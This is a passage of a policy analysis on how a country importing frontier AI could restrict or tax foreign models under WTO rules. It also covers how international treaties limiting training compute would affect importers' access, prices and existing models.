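A World Trade Organization (WTO) dispute over shrimp shows how to write a rule on equivalent safety. The United States had banned shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles as it did. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the United States, partly because it insisted that other countries use essentially the same methods. The United States then agreed to accept other methods that were equally effective, and the Appellate Body approved the revised rule in 2001. The case concerned goods, but the exceptions for services have similar wording.

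| Import rule | Main legal risk | What would help the defence |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Very little | Nothing needed |
| Open-weight models only | A quota of zero on hosted services | Evidence that payments increase a danger to life |
| Models released before a date | A quota of zero on newer models | The same date for domestic models |
| Capability ceiling | A quota of zero on stronger models | Published tests that apply to everyone |
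| Equivalent safety rules | Unequal treatment of exporting countries | Accepting any rules that work as well |
| Levy | Worse treatment than domestic AI | The same charge on domestic suppliers |

WTO members agreed in 1998 not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, and many trade agreements contain a similar promise. A government should therefore write the levy as a domestic tax on all frontier AI services. GATS also has a security exception, but it mainly covers military supplies, nuclear materials and emergencies in international relations, so it is less suited to a long-term fear of losing control of AI.

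The WTO is unlikely to punish a country quickly. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States has blocked appointments, so a government that loses a case can delay the outcome indefinitely by appealing. Antigua won the right to retaliate against $21 million of American trade a year, which was too little to make the United States comply fully. A small importer has more to fear from direct pressure by the American government, as Canada found when it tried to tax digital services.

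### If the producer countries join

If the United States and China signed a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, imports of new frontier models would stop, because no member could train any. The charge of contradiction would disappear too, since subscriptions could no longer fund stronger models within the treaty's rules.

The importing country could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained above the treaty's main limit by mid-2025, many of them with open weights. Their treaty would also allow exemptions for narrow systems, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above the limit if inspectors supervised the training. A country could import these systems or perhaps build them itself.

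Developers could also keep old models up to date, since the treaty would allow further training of up to 10^23 operations. For a model with a trillion parameters, that is enough to process about 17 billion tokens, more than twice the text of the English Wikipedia. A supplier could add recent laws and medical findings without making the model much more capable. It could also let the model search current documents, which would require no training.

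However, importers might pay more. Under the treaty, nobody could legally train a model to match the leading ones, so their owners would keep their lead. The treaty would also let its governing council limit AI chip production to replacements and modest growth. If demand for AI kept rising, customers would have to compete for computing power. An importing country should therefore ask for price limits or compulsory licences before it signs.

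A treaty that limited only computation would let imported AI keep improving. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that better data and algorithms would still produce stronger models. If the computation needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, then in a little under six years developers could match Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train, with a legal training run of 10^24. Scher and colleagues would restrict research on algorithms to prevent this.

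Importers could lose some existing models as well. Sanders and Casar propose a new American agency to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of superintelligence, which their summary defines broadly. Leahy and Alfour suggest sanctions or tariffs on countries that "automate too much of their economy", so heavy use of imported AI could itself become a violation. If a country stayed outside the treaty, members would refuse to sell it AI chips, and Scher and colleagues say they could also cut off its access to hosted models.

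Most proposals are for temporary limits. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would decide when development could safely resume, with gradual increases in the limit on computation. Members could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. An importing country could revise its rules for foreign models in those four months, but it could not build a frontier developer.
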